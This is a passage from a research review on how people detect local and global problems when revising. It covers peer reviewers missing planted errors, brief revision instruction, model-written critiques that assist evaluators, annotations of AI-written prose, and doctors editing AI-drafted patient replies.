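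Less experienced people with a precise definition of the task thus outperformed the journals' normal reviewers. Experience may still be useful, since the two groups also differed in training and tools, and the senior reviewers may have been thinking about whether the trial was worth doing. Reviewers using a checklist of this sort also check whether information is present, which is a narrower task than judging whether the argument holds. A paper can describe its outcomes fully and still draw a conclusion that they don't support.

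Schroter and colleagues tried to improve both reviewers' knowledge and their understanding of the task. One group attended a full day of training in what editors want and how to appraise a trial critically, another studied similar material alone, and a control group received nothing. In the next report they reviewed, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Both kinds of training helped reviewers find roughly one more error, but they still missed about six. About six months later, the advantage was no longer clear. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

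### Expertise, time and subject knowledge

These results seem at first to contradict the claim that experts find global problems. Medical reviewers are highly educated and write papers themselves, and these reviewers were asked directly to look for weaknesses. Most still missed most of the major faults, including a conclusion that did not follow.

The claim, however, is mainly a comparison between experts and novices, and none of the three flawed-manuscript experiments included novices. First-year medical students might have found far fewer errors than the experts did. The experiments do rule out the stronger claim that experts reliably find global problems. Even the experts who revised the coach's letter missed many of its planted problems, though a letter is far easier to hold in mind than a clinical trial.

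Baxt's figures partly support the comparative claim, since his reviewers found a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones. Students who hunt for spelling mistakes would presumably find a larger share of the minor ones. But Baxt's reviewers may have noticed some minor errors without bothering to report them, which could explain the difference.

The reviewers were also experts in medicine and research methods, and had not been chosen for skill in revising. A professional editor might have compared the conclusion with the results as a matter of routine but missed the biased randomisation. Schroter and colleagues worried that the topics would be outside reviewers' fields, so they used only trials of medical records and communication, which matter in every branch of medicine. Reviewers are therefore less likely to have missed errors because they didn't know the subject, but few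 can have known a topic well enough to spot a doubtful figure.

Measures of expertise do not predict good reviewing very well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 experienced reviewers and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Most of the characteristics they examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict better reviews. But earlier observational research cited by Schroter and colleagues linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing, so the evidence on training is mixed.

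Editors seem able to recognise good reviewers from their work. In a study that used a fictitious manuscript, Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was only weakly related to their ability to detect flaws. Past success at finding problems in texts may be a better qualification for the task than a professional title.

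Of the possible explanations for the misses, lack of time has the weakest evidence. Schroter and colleagues gave reviewers three weeks and asked how long they had spent, but did not assign some of them to spend longer. Training helped reviewers find more errors without spending noticeably more time. All three groups spent less time on the third report than on the earlier ones, but their scores did not fall. More time would probably help a reviewer who is rushing, but is less likely to help one who doesn't think to compare the conclusion with the results.

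Journals compensate for missed errors by using more than one reviewer. If each reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of finding a given error, as in the first of Schroter's reports, and the reviewers work independently, two will together find about 50 per cent of the errors and three will find about 64 per cent. The true figures are likely to be lower, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. A third specialist in trial methods will most likely report the biased randomisation again, whereas someone with different knowledge, or with instructions to check only whether each conclusion follows from the results, is more likely to find a new error.

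## Experiments that teach or prompt people to look for larger problems

Novice writers may leave larger problems alone because they cannot find them, or because they don't think finding them is their job. Researchers can help separate these explanations by prompting students to look for larger problems and checking whether the students start to fix them. The effects of longer training are harder to interpret, because weeks of practice may change both students' skills and their view of what they ought to do.

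### Eight minutes of instruction

In *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, Wallace and Hayes (1991) gave two groups of first-year students a text to revise. They gave one group eight minutes of instruction beforehand on how to revise globally, and asked the other only to make the text better.

Judges found significantly more global revision in the instructed students' versions and rated those versions significantly higher for quality. The higher ratings matter because large changes can harm a text, as when students rewrote the coach's letter and added new problems.

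The improvement also seemed to be spread across the students rather than due to a few who did very well. Most of the instructed students could apparently revise globally but would not have done so unprompted. Eight minutes is too short to teach anyone much about argument or audience, but long enough to tell a student revising the clinic memo to read to the end before changing anything and to consider whether the volunteers would want to help after reading it.

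The experiment was small, with 38 students according to an earlier version with the same title (Wallace and Hayes, 1990). The instruction also covered how to revise globally, so it may have given students a simple method as well as a broader idea of what revision involves. A third group, told to look for larger problems but not how, would have shown the effect of the request alone.

Part of the method may be simple. In *Research*, a blog post about the article, RayS (2011) quotes its description of experts, who read the whole text to identify major problems, and novices, who began making changes immediately and went on to search for local errors. RayS wonders what would happen if teachers just told students to read their whole draft before revising. The experiment would be useful because a student who starts correcting at the first sentence may not notice that the last paragraph contradicts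 it.

### Which students benefit

People find fewer problems in their own writing than in other people's, so a prompt that works on a supplied text might fail on a student's own draft. *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?* (Wallace, Hayes and colleagues, 1996) tested this with students who had drafted college application letters. Students prompted to revise globally improved their letters more than those who received no prompt.

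Wallace and colleagues then gave the same writing task to college students with low scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American admissions test. This time the prompt did not improve the revisions. They concluded that the prompt may help students at the normal entry level but not those at a basic level.

Each explanation therefore seems to fit some students. The entry-level students had mainly misunderstood the task, while the basic-level students may have lacked a skill it required. That skill may be reading, since students with low verbal scores are often weak readers, and a reader who cannot work out the gist of a letter will not notice when the letter has none. Alternatively, the basic-level students may have found the larger problems but been unable to fix them, like the students who told Sommers they knew something larger was wrong. Researchers could check by asking basic-level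 students to mark and explain the problems before revising.

An improvement in one experiment and none in another does not prove that the prompt works better for stronger students, because the second experiment may have missed a small benefit. A firmer test would include stronger and weaker students in the same experiment and compare how much the prompt helped each group.

### Cards that name the problem

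In a 1983 experiment, Bereiter and Scardamalia gave sixth- and twelfth-graders more specific help. The pupils first marked problems in essays in green or red. They then received 13 diagnostic cards with comments such as "Incomplete idea" and "Hard to tell what the main point is", and chose the comment that best fitted the essay as a whole, or a particular paragraph or sentence. Finally, they suggested a revision without carrying it out.

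Becker reports that this kind of support improved the pupils' diagnoses. The cards probably helped in two ways. A pupil who feels uneasy about a paragraph but can't explain why may recognise the complaint on a card. A pupil who usually corrects spelling may also learn from the cards that a teacher considers a missing main point a fault worth reporting.

The experiment could not show whether better diagnosis leads to better writing, because the pupils did not revise the essays. Other work by the same researchers gives reason to doubt that it does. When students paused before or during writing, the researchers handed them planning cards. Some cards had prompts for developing ideas, and others had prompts for reconsidering earlier decisions. The students reflected more, especially when the experimenter chose the card, but their writing did not get better. The younger pupils who followed the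 compare, diagnose and operate routine also usually failed to improve their sentences.

The college students in Wallace and Hayes's experiment produced better texts after only eight minutes of help, but they had probably already learned ways of reorganising a text or changing its emphasis that many younger pupils had not. A child who has never moved a paragraph can read on a card that the essay is in the wrong order and still not know how to fix it.

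Writers may also have a language skill but be unable to get at it when they need it. Bracewell, in *Writing as a Cognitive Activity*, argues from research on how children write that this is their main obstacle. A child may readily explain who "she" is when a friend looks puzzled, but leave the same pronoun unclear in a story because nobody is there to look puzzled. The child has the skill, and may even know that stories should be clear, but lacks a cue to use it at the right moment.

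Revisers who have misunderstood the task may need to be told only once, but those who depend on cues will need them each time, at least until looking for larger problems becomes a habit. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by testing them again without the cues.

### Training on readers' difficulties

Karen Schriver tested writers without their aids after about six weeks of teaching. She had worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Communications Design Center, where writers improved documents by asking people to think aloud as they used them. The center's writers seemed to plan texts much better than people with years of editing experience. She suspected that watching readers struggle had taught them to anticipate difficulties even when no reader was present.

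In *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, Schriver (1992) reports a study of 117 third- and fourth-year college students from ten professional writing classes. Five of the classes, with 43 students in total, used her method. Their teachers gave them ten badly written sets of instructions for a university computer system. The instructions had no spelling or grammatical errors, but they had faults such as missing examples, misleading headings and unclear procedures.

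For each text, students underlined whatever they thought would trouble a beginner and wrote a sentence diagnosing each problem. They then read a transcript of a real beginner thinking aloud while trying to understand the text, and used it to find and diagnose problems they had missed. For instance, one text mentioned commands to "fill text", and the beginner guessed that this meant putting data from one text into another. The teachers did not discuss the method or give feedback until the series ended, so any improvement had to come from the practice and the transcripts.

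The other five classes, with 74 students, learned to consider their readers through more familiar methods, including role-playing, guides to analysing an audience and comments from classmates. Their teachers gave them detailed feedback on how well their papers met readers' needs.

Before and after the teaching, both groups predicted where and why first-year students would have trouble with short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek*. Schriver had already asked 30 first-year students to think aloud while reading the articles. She counted part of a text as a real problem if at least three of them had difficulty with it. She could therefore check the predictions against readers' difficulties rather than an expert's opinion.

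The students trained on transcripts increased their average number of accurate predictions from 3.25 to 5.25, a rise of 62 per cent. The control group's average went from 3.04 to 2.46, not a significant change. Schriver took false alarms into account and found that the trained students had become significantly better than the control group at telling real problems from passages that caused no trouble, so they had not simply started marking everything.

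She then classified a sample of 400 of the students' diagnoses and used it to estimate averages for everyone. She did this in more than one way, so each diagnosis contributes both to the first two rows of this table and to the last two:

| Average diagnoses per student per text | Transcript group before | Transcript group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.98 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
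| Local | 3.70 | 3.61 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| Something missing from the text | 0.84 | 3.76 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Something wrong with what the text contains | 3.84 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 2.24 |

The trained students made almost four times as many global diagnoses as before, and they still made nearly as many local ones. Most of the global diagnoses concerned coherence, logic and organisation.

The increase in diagnoses of missing material matters especially because the knowledge effect makes omissions hard to notice. Traxler and Gernsbacher propose that writers need three mental pictures: one of their ideas, one of the text, and one of how readers will interpret it. Writers find the third hard to form because they have to see the text as someone without their knowledge would. A transcript shows a writer how such a reader understood the text, and after ten transcripts students may be able to imagine the reader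 for themselves.

Better task definition alone probably does not explain the whole gain. Even in the first test, Schriver asked both groups to predict readers' problems, a much broader task than correcting sentences, yet about four-fifths of the diagnoses were local. However, ten lessons with texts that had no spelling or grammar errors may also have taught students that the important problems lay elsewhere.

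The trained students also had the advantage of practising the test procedure. Familiarity can't explain everything, since they had practised on computer instructions and the test used science articles. A comparison group that marked and diagnosed the same ten texts but never saw a transcript would have shown how much the readers' comments contributed.

Schriver gives class sizes of 12 to 22, so the five trained classes should have had at least 60 students, but the results include only 43. If the missing students were less diligent, the average gain may be too high. The test also measured only prediction and diagnosis, so it did not show whether the students could fix the problems they had learned to see.

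### Reviewing classmates' work

Schriver's control group provides some evidence about peer review in classrooms. These students worked in small groups once or twice a week and regularly critiqued one another's papers, so they had plenty of practice with texts they had not written. Yet their global diagnoses rose only slightly, from 0.92 per text at the start to 0.99 at the end.

Younger pupils may treat peer review as proofreading. Town studied one class of sixth-graders who edited and rewrote a standard text. They were much more concerned with mechanics than with content, and they edited almost entirely by correcting errors. Because Town studied a single class, it is hard to tell whether the pupils could not judge the content or thought that "editing" did not include it. A simple way to find out would be to use Wallace and Hayes's method and give half of such a class the same text with instructions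 to look for larger problems.

Reviewing other people's work therefore gives students a chance to find global problems, but doesn't ensure that they will look for them. Two students who exchange copies of the clinic memo may correct "recieve" for each other every week without either questioning the figures.

### Critiques written by a language model

Unlike a card with a general comment, a language model can give reviewers a cue about the specific text they are reading. In an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries and showed the criticisms to human reviewers (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022).

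Each summary covered one aspect of a longer passage, such as the setting of a story. The researchers' best model wrote some summaries and people wrote others, including misleading ones that the researchers requested, with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Reviewers had to write as many criticisms as they could, with no time limit. Half of the reviews were unassisted. In the other half, the reviewer saw up to eight criticisms by the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

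| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws that reviewers found | 27% | 45% |
| Reviewers' criticisms that the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which reviewers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The first three rows concern the misleading summaries. The people who wrote them had recorded the intended flaws, so the researchers could check whether reviewers had found those flaws or had only accepted plausible criticisms. The instructions asked for every possible criticism, so misunderstanding the task is not an obvious reason for the low unassisted score. But reviewers were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may have missed a flaw because they never reached the part that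 would have exposed it.

Saunders and colleagues sorted the criticisms by severity and type, which do not correspond exactly to local and global problems. Reviewers found more major and critical flaws, but the largest increase was in minor ones. Among the types, criticisms that the summary left something out increased most, while those about inaccuracy rose modestly. Help with omissions is valuable because they are hard to see on the page, but a criticism of an omission can be trivial. These results do not show that the model made reviewers much better at judging an argument or its fit to an audience.

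The reviewers may also have searched less themselves. With help they found about 50 per cent more flaws overall, but they adopted about as many criticisms from the model as they had found in total without help. This implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own as they had without help. Some of the missing criticisms were probably of flaws already on the model's list. The reviewers may have missed other flaws because the list made the job seem nearly finished.

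The same researchers found a similar gap between detection and diagnosis in the models. They compared how well a model could detect flawed answers with how well it could write criticisms identifying the flaws. Their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their criticisms, and they found no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. A reviewer should therefore not treat the absence of criticism as evidence that a draft is sound.

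The researchers also tested whether explaining a problem helps to fix it, using models in place of human authors. A model rewrote a summary either directly or after receiving a criticism of it, which resembles the choice between rewriting and revising by diagnosis. Criticism appeared to help only when the researchers generated several criticisms and selected the best. Even then, generating several direct rewrites and selecting the best seemed to work at least as well. Human authors may respond differently, since they can ask what a comment means and may know facts that the model does not.

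These results are from 2022, and language models have improved greatly since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would add. In this experiment, larger models wrote summaries that people found harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster.

With more help, the number of invalid criticisms also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because reviewers made more criticisms in total. The share that were valid hardly changed. Reviewers edited only about 15 per cent of the criticisms they adopted. An author who receives such a review can fix more real faults, but could also spoil more sound passages by carelessly acting on invalid criticisms.

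## What readers mark when they edit or annotate AI-written text

Several research teams have given people AI-written text and recorded every mark or edit they made. These records can show which kinds of problems people notice and choose to act on. Because the researchers did not plant the faults, they don't know how many there were to find.

### Lay readers and GPT-3

Some of the earliest marks come from crowd workers with no special knowledge of language models. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues paid them to look for problems in single paragraphs of news. Some paragraphs came from real news articles. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and three smaller models wrote the others by continuing the articles' opening sentences. The workers did not know who or what had written each paragraph.

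The workers first had to pass a long training test. For each problem they found, they selected the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose one of ten types, rated its severity and explained what was wrong. Ten people read every paragraph because pilot studies had shown that a single reader would miss many problems, although most of those the reader marked were real. The full collection has more than 41,000 marks on about 1,300 paragraphs.

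Two of the ten types are not errors. "Technical jargon" covers terms that a reader needs expertise to understand, and "needs Google" covers claims that a reader would have to look up. "Needs Google" made up about 40 per cent of all marks on GPT-3's paragraphs. Dou and colleagues had told workers not to look anything up, so they might have given a false claim this mark, or left it unmarked if it sounded right.

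The most common actual error in GPT-3's text was "off-prompt", meaning that the paragraph strayed from its opening sentence or contradicted it. In one training example, a paragraph about dogs taking the place of children mentions how seldom people visit the dentist. Lay readers also agreed more about off-prompt errors than about grammar and usage. For 88 per cent of the text that a worker marked as off-prompt, at least one of the other nine workers had chosen the same label. For grammar and usage, the figure was 30 per cent.

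The research on novices would not lead us to expect this, but there are ordinary explanations. GPT-3 changed the subject so abruptly that readers could hardly miss it, and the workers had been trained to look for this. Dou and colleagues also left the mildest grammar marks out of their analysis because workers often disagreed about them, which lowers the count of local problems. And "off-prompt" was the error workers marked most often in the human articles too, so some off-prompt marks are probably false alarms.

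Better models did not have fewer errors of every kind. Readers marked fewer self-contradictions in the smallest model's text than in most of the others', apparently because it was too incoherent to contain clear claims that could conflict. The method of selecting words also affected how many errors readers marked in GPT-3's text. When GPT-3 always used the most likely next word, with a penalty for repetition, they marked about as few errors as in human articles.

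### Professional writers editing fiction

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) worked with smoother text and more skilled readers. They first asked eight people with training in creative writing to edit 200 AI-written paragraphs and label each problem in their own words. The writers produced about 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories.

Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The paragraphs averaged 205 words. More than three-quarters were literary fiction, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. For each edit, a writer selected a passage, rewrote or deleted it, and chose a category. The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph.

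| Category | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense together | 17% |

About three-quarters of the edits replaced text, 18 per cent deleted it and only 8 per cent inserted anything substantial. These shares were similar for all three models. Sommers's students also mostly substituted and deleted, and seldom added or reordered, but the people making these edits were trained writers, several of them working editors. Their edits may reflect the task more than their habits, because selecting a passage and rewriting it suits replacement better than reorganisation.

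Chakrabarty and colleagues also used software to estimate how far each edit changed the meaning, which comes close to Faigley and Witte's basic division between revisions that change meaning and those that don't. Excluding deletions, 70 per cent of edits were classed as preserving meaning. The researchers set the cut-off after inspecting 100 edits and acknowledge that it is fuzzy. Software of this kind might also miss a one-word change that reverses a claim.

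Some small edits changed a passage considerably. One writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words floating between the characters with the detail that a woman hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black, which gave the scene a specific source of tension.

The number and kinds of edits also varied with the quality of the paragraph. Writers made about ten edits to paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10, and two or three to those they rated 10. Edits for awkward phrasing and cliché fell as ratings rose, while those for unnecessary exposition and missing detail stayed fairly constant and so made up a larger share of the edits to better paragraphs. If this pattern holds for newer models, editors who look mainly for clumsy wording will find less and less to fix, even though the text still has unnecessary exposition and missing detail.

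### Copy-editors marking "slop"

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) shows how people mark complete articles, which studies of fiction paragraphs cannot do. It used news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search queries averaging 55 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the AI articles. The collection also included the human originals, so some of the marks concern human writing.

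"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI text, and people use it loosely. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 experts in writing, language technology and related fields to define it, and reduced their answers to seven codes. Three copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then read every text in full, decided whether it was slop, and marked passages with the codes. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers:

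| Code | What it covers | Share of the 55 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 74.5% |
| Tone | Unsuitable tone, unnatural or wordy language, needlessly difficult words | 70.9% |
| Relevance | Material that does not serve the text's purpose | 69.1% |
| Coherence | Poor organisation, inconsistent argument | 50.9% |
| Density | Many words with little information | 49.1% |
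| Bias | A missing or inappropriate point of view | 32.7% |
| Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 30.9% |

These percentages seem to include any text in which at least one of the three copy-editors used the code. One copy-editor marked 12.6 passages per article, while the other two marked 5.9 and 3.7. The code for density appears in about half of the texts, but in only 7 per cent when the heaviest marker is excluded, so the higher figure reflects that copy-editor's habits more than the prose.

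All three copy-editors objected to a passage about Roman physicians who treated injured gladiators, because it was irrelevant to the article. Each sentence in the passage is clear, so a reader can spot the problem only by considering the article's purpose.

Relevance was also the strongest predictor of whether a copy-editor would call a text slop, followed by density and tone. Texts with more marks were more likely to be called slop. However, the copy-editors made that judgment before marking anything, and a reader who has just called a text slop may look harder for reasons.

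### Agreeing on the place but not the fault

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked three of their writers to edit the same 50 paragraphs. The overlap between the text that two writers selected averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.23 when only selections with the same category of problem counted as matches. One writer marked the description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" as a cliché, and another marked it as unnecessary exposition.

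The copy-editors similarly agreed more about which passages to mark than about which codes to give a text. Between 64 and 80 per cent of marked passages overlapped with another reader's marks, depending on the pair. But no code had a kappa above 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The copy-editors agreed hardly better than chance on whether a text was slop, with a kappa of at most 0.11 for any pair.

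Experienced readers seem to agree more about detection than about diagnosis, as the 1986 model uses those terms. The measures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a reader who marks a lot will overlap with others by chance. The categories also overlap. For example, a worn-out simile may be both a cliché and unnecessary. A wrong diagnosis matters less when both diagnoses suggest the same repair, which here is to cut the simile.

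Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether language models edit better when a professional finds the problems first. A model rewrote either passages that a professional had selected and labelled or passages it had selected and labelled itself. Writers who ranked the results from 1 (best) to 3 gave both versions the same average rank, 1.99. They ranked paragraphs edited entirely by professionals at about 1.5 and the unedited originals at about 2.5. The models were apparently worse than the professionals at rewriting, even when a professional had already found and labelled the problems.

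GPT-5 was less successful at reproducing the copy-editors' marks. Shaib and colleagues gave it one code at a time and asked it to find matching passages in the news articles. It marked something in 80 per cent of the articles, and human readers had marked 81 per cent of those. Choosing articles at random would have done about as well, because the readers had marked 82 per cent of all the articles. GPT-5 rarely selected the same words as the copy-editors, so its list of problems would be a poor substitute for theirs.

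### Students and tutors revising AI drafts

Students and teachers who revise AI drafts have to hand in or send the result, unlike people who mark text for a study, who don't use it afterwards. Researchers have recorded some of these revisions, but they have mostly classified the edits by size or operation.

*Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (2025) reports 266 edits, coded as insertions, deletions and replacements, in screen recordings of 25 students learning English as a foreign language. *Product vs. Process* (2025) also reports 266 edits from 25 recordings and compares them with 39 finished compositions. AI had written a median of 89.5 per cent of the text in those compositions. The students had added their own words a median of five times, though one did so 34 times.

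Short edits were the most common type in both the recordings (155 of 266, or 58 per cent) and the compositions (202 of 261, or 77 per cent). The recordings include students moving or deleting AI text, but the compositions show only where a student's own words remain. A teacher who judged the revision from the finished composition would therefore miss some of the larger changes. Comparisons of successive drafts have the same weakness.

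Short edits can fix global problems, but if a composition is nearly 90 per cent machine-written and the student intervened in only five places, the student probably did not rework the argument much. It is also unclear how many of these students thought the argument needed reworking.

A more recent record comes from professionals. For *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google language model for teaching. The tutors could approve each message the model drafted for a pupil, edit it or rewrite it completely:

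| Tutor's action | Messages | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without changes | 2,691 | 74.4% |
| Changed by up to 10 characters | About 164 | 4.5% |
| Changed by more than 10 characters | About 762 | 21.1% |
| All drafts | 3,617 | 100% |

Tutors changed more than ten characters in over four-fifths of the messages they edited, although one character was the most common amount of change. The smallest edits mostly removed emojis or adjusted the style. The number of characters changed does not indicate whether a tutor corrected the mathematics or reworded some encouragement.

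A tutor may approve a message because they missed a fault or decided that fixing it was not worth making the pupil wait, so approval does not show that the message was sound.

### The marks sorted by level

The three annotated collections use different categories, which the next table sorts into local and global. The last column lists categories that include both kinds. It also lists errors of fact, because they may be confined to a single sentence but only someone who knows or works out the truth can notice them.

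| Collection | Local | Global | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues: 627 errors in GPT-3 paragraphs | Grammar and usage 126 | Off-prompt 167, self-contradiction 61 | Redundant 115, incoherent 97, common sense 39, encyclopedic facts 14, mathematics 9 |
| *Total* | *20%* | *36%* | *44%* |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: 8,035 edits | Awkward wording 28%, sentence structure 20%, cliché 17% | None | Exposition 18%, the three smaller categories 17% |
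| *Total* | *65%* | *0%* | *35%* |
| Shaib and colleagues: 208 uses of a code, counted once per text | None | Relevance 38, bias 18 | Structure 41, tone 39, coherence 28, density 27, factuality 17 |
| *Total* | *0%* | *27%* | *73%* |

The first row uses Dou and colleagues' average counts for samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, without the two types that are not errors. One sum in that row is off by one because of rounding. The percentages are approximate because the individual counts add up to slightly less than the published total. The third row converts the copy-editors' percentages back into numbers of texts.

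Only the professional writers' edits were clearly mostly local. Global problems made up between 36 and 80 per cent of the lay readers' marks and between 27 and 100 per cent of the copy-editors', depending on whether the doubtful categories are all counted as local or all as global. The sorting is also open to argument. Purple prose, for instance, is usually a local problem, but its share is known only in combination with two other categories.

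The lay readers and professional writers marked different kinds of text using different lists of categories, so the results don't show that lay readers are better at finding global problems. The lay readers had text that often strayed from its subject, while the writers had fluent short passages of fiction. None of the writers' categories is clearly global and none of the copy-editors' is clearly local, so the result partly depends on what each list let people record.

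### What the shares leave open

Suppose all three groups had marked the polished clinic memo. A reader who saw that the figures did not support the conclusion could have used Dou and colleagues' categories for mathematics or common sense, or Shaib and colleagues' code for factuality. A writer working for Chakrabarty and colleagues would have had to choose "other" and supply a name. Only the copy-editors had an obvious code, tone, for the threat to the volunteers.

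The writers chose "other" only ten times in 8,035 edits and told the researchers that the categories were complete. The eight writers in the earlier round, who could invent their own labels, had also concentrated on wording, repetition and detail, so the preset list can't fully explain why the edits were local. But both rounds asked writers to select passages, and a writer who thinks a paragraph begins in the wrong place has no faulty phrase to select.

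The texts also limited what people could find. A single paragraph cannot have its main point on the wrong page or repeat an argument from three sections earlier, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss problems of structure and theme. Short texts can still contain global faults, as the memo does, with two in about 120 words. But fiction rarely argues from evidence, so an editor who never corrects the logic of a short story may still be very good at correcting the logic of a report.

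Instructions probably affect what readers mark as much as the text does. The copy-editors' instructions were to read the whole text, consider its purpose and audience, and mark the most significant issues rather than everything possible. In *Revising LLM Text to (Re)Discover Rhetoric in a Graduate Seminar*, a teacher describes asking students to make at least 20 changes, large or small, to AI-written text and log them. The teacher's own changes were almost all about purpose, audience and persuasion, and included adding a personal reason for writing about the poem. Because this was one person teaching a lesson on rhetoric, the example shows what an editor can do with an AI draft but isn't evidence of what editors usually do.

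A fairer test would give the same people similar drafts under different instructions. *Tracking Editorial Footprints* used part of this design by having 15 undergraduates work with ChatGPT on one task quickly and on another thoroughly. Researchers could instead ask people to correct the wording in one draft and check the argument in another, then see whether the level of the edits changed.

Counting marks also gives every fault the same weight. Ten awkward phrases get ten marks, whereas one irrelevant section may get only one, even if it does more harm. In Dou and colleagues' collection, the marks for more abstract faults covered more words, so counting words instead of marks would give global problems a larger share.

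The most serious gap in this evidence is that we don't know how many faults nobody marked, since even ten readers can all miss the same false claim. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The first writer may have fixed real faults that the others missed, or may prefer heavier editing. In the GPT-3 study, a single worker typically marked only 31 per cent of the text that any of the other nine had called off-prompt, and 9 per cent of the text they had called self-contradictory.

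Without the number of missed faults, a high share of local marks has more than one explanation. Imagine that editors make 80 marks on a set of reports, 60 local and 20 global:

| | Faults in the reports | Faults marked | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editors overlook global faults** | 100 local, 100 global | 60 local, 20 global | 60% of local, 20% of global |
| **The reports have fewer global faults** | 150 local, 50 global | 60 local, 20 global | 40% of each |

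If three-quarters of the marks are local, the editors may need help finding larger problems, or they may be equally good at finding both kinds and the drafts may have mostly local problems. An employer cannot tell which is true from the edits alone, unless somebody knows what is wrong with the drafts before the editors see them.

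## Trials in which reviewers check AI drafts with known errors

Some researchers have tested how many errors people leave in AI drafts by giving reviewers drafts with known errors. In older trials with human-written manuscripts, reviewers for medical journals missed most of the planted errors. The trials with AI drafts are smaller and mostly medical.

### Doctors answering patients' messages

Some clinics now use a language model to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through a website called a patient portal. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether doctors catch the errors in these drafts. They asked 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to edit and "send" replies to 18 simulated messages. Four of the AI drafts contained errors, which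 Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. The table sorts them into local, factual and global errors.

| Error in the draft | Kind | What a doctor needs to do to see it | Doctors who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medicine | Local | Read the word letter by letter | At most 7 of 20 |
| Out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Factual | Know the current advice, or look it up | At most 7 of 20 |
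| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Global | Compare the reply with the patient's symptoms | At most 7 of 20 |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug | Global | Compare the reply with the child's symptoms | 5 of 20 |

On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

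These figures imply that some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine (45 per cent of 20) sent any one draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else in each faulty draft. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, where 15 doctors missed the error, at least six must have done so. Edits are therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked a draft, and a clinic that counted them to measure its doctors' attention would have been falsely reassured.

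The global errors resemble a problem doctors meet in ordinary consultations. For example, a patient might write that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and the draft might recommend rest and a warm compress. Every sentence might be good advice for a strained muscle, so the doctor will find the fault only by rereading the patient's message and asking what else could cause those symptoms. A doctor who sees the job as tidying a reply has little reason to do this.

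The misspelled medicine is more surprising, since research on novices suggests that local faults are the easiest to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The trial had only one misspelling, so we cannot say much about local errors in general. Some doctors may have recognized the medicine without noticing the misspelling. Others may have noticed it and left it, which would also count as a miss because Biro and colleagues scored the edited replies.

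It is also unclear how far the AI drafts caused the misses, because no group of doctors answered the same messages without a draft. Some might have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis anyway. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Ninety per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts safe to use. Those opinions were less unreasonable than the miss rate makes them look, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted errors.

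Doctors seem more selective in real clinics than in the simulation, where they had to deal with every draft and their choices had no consequences for a patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

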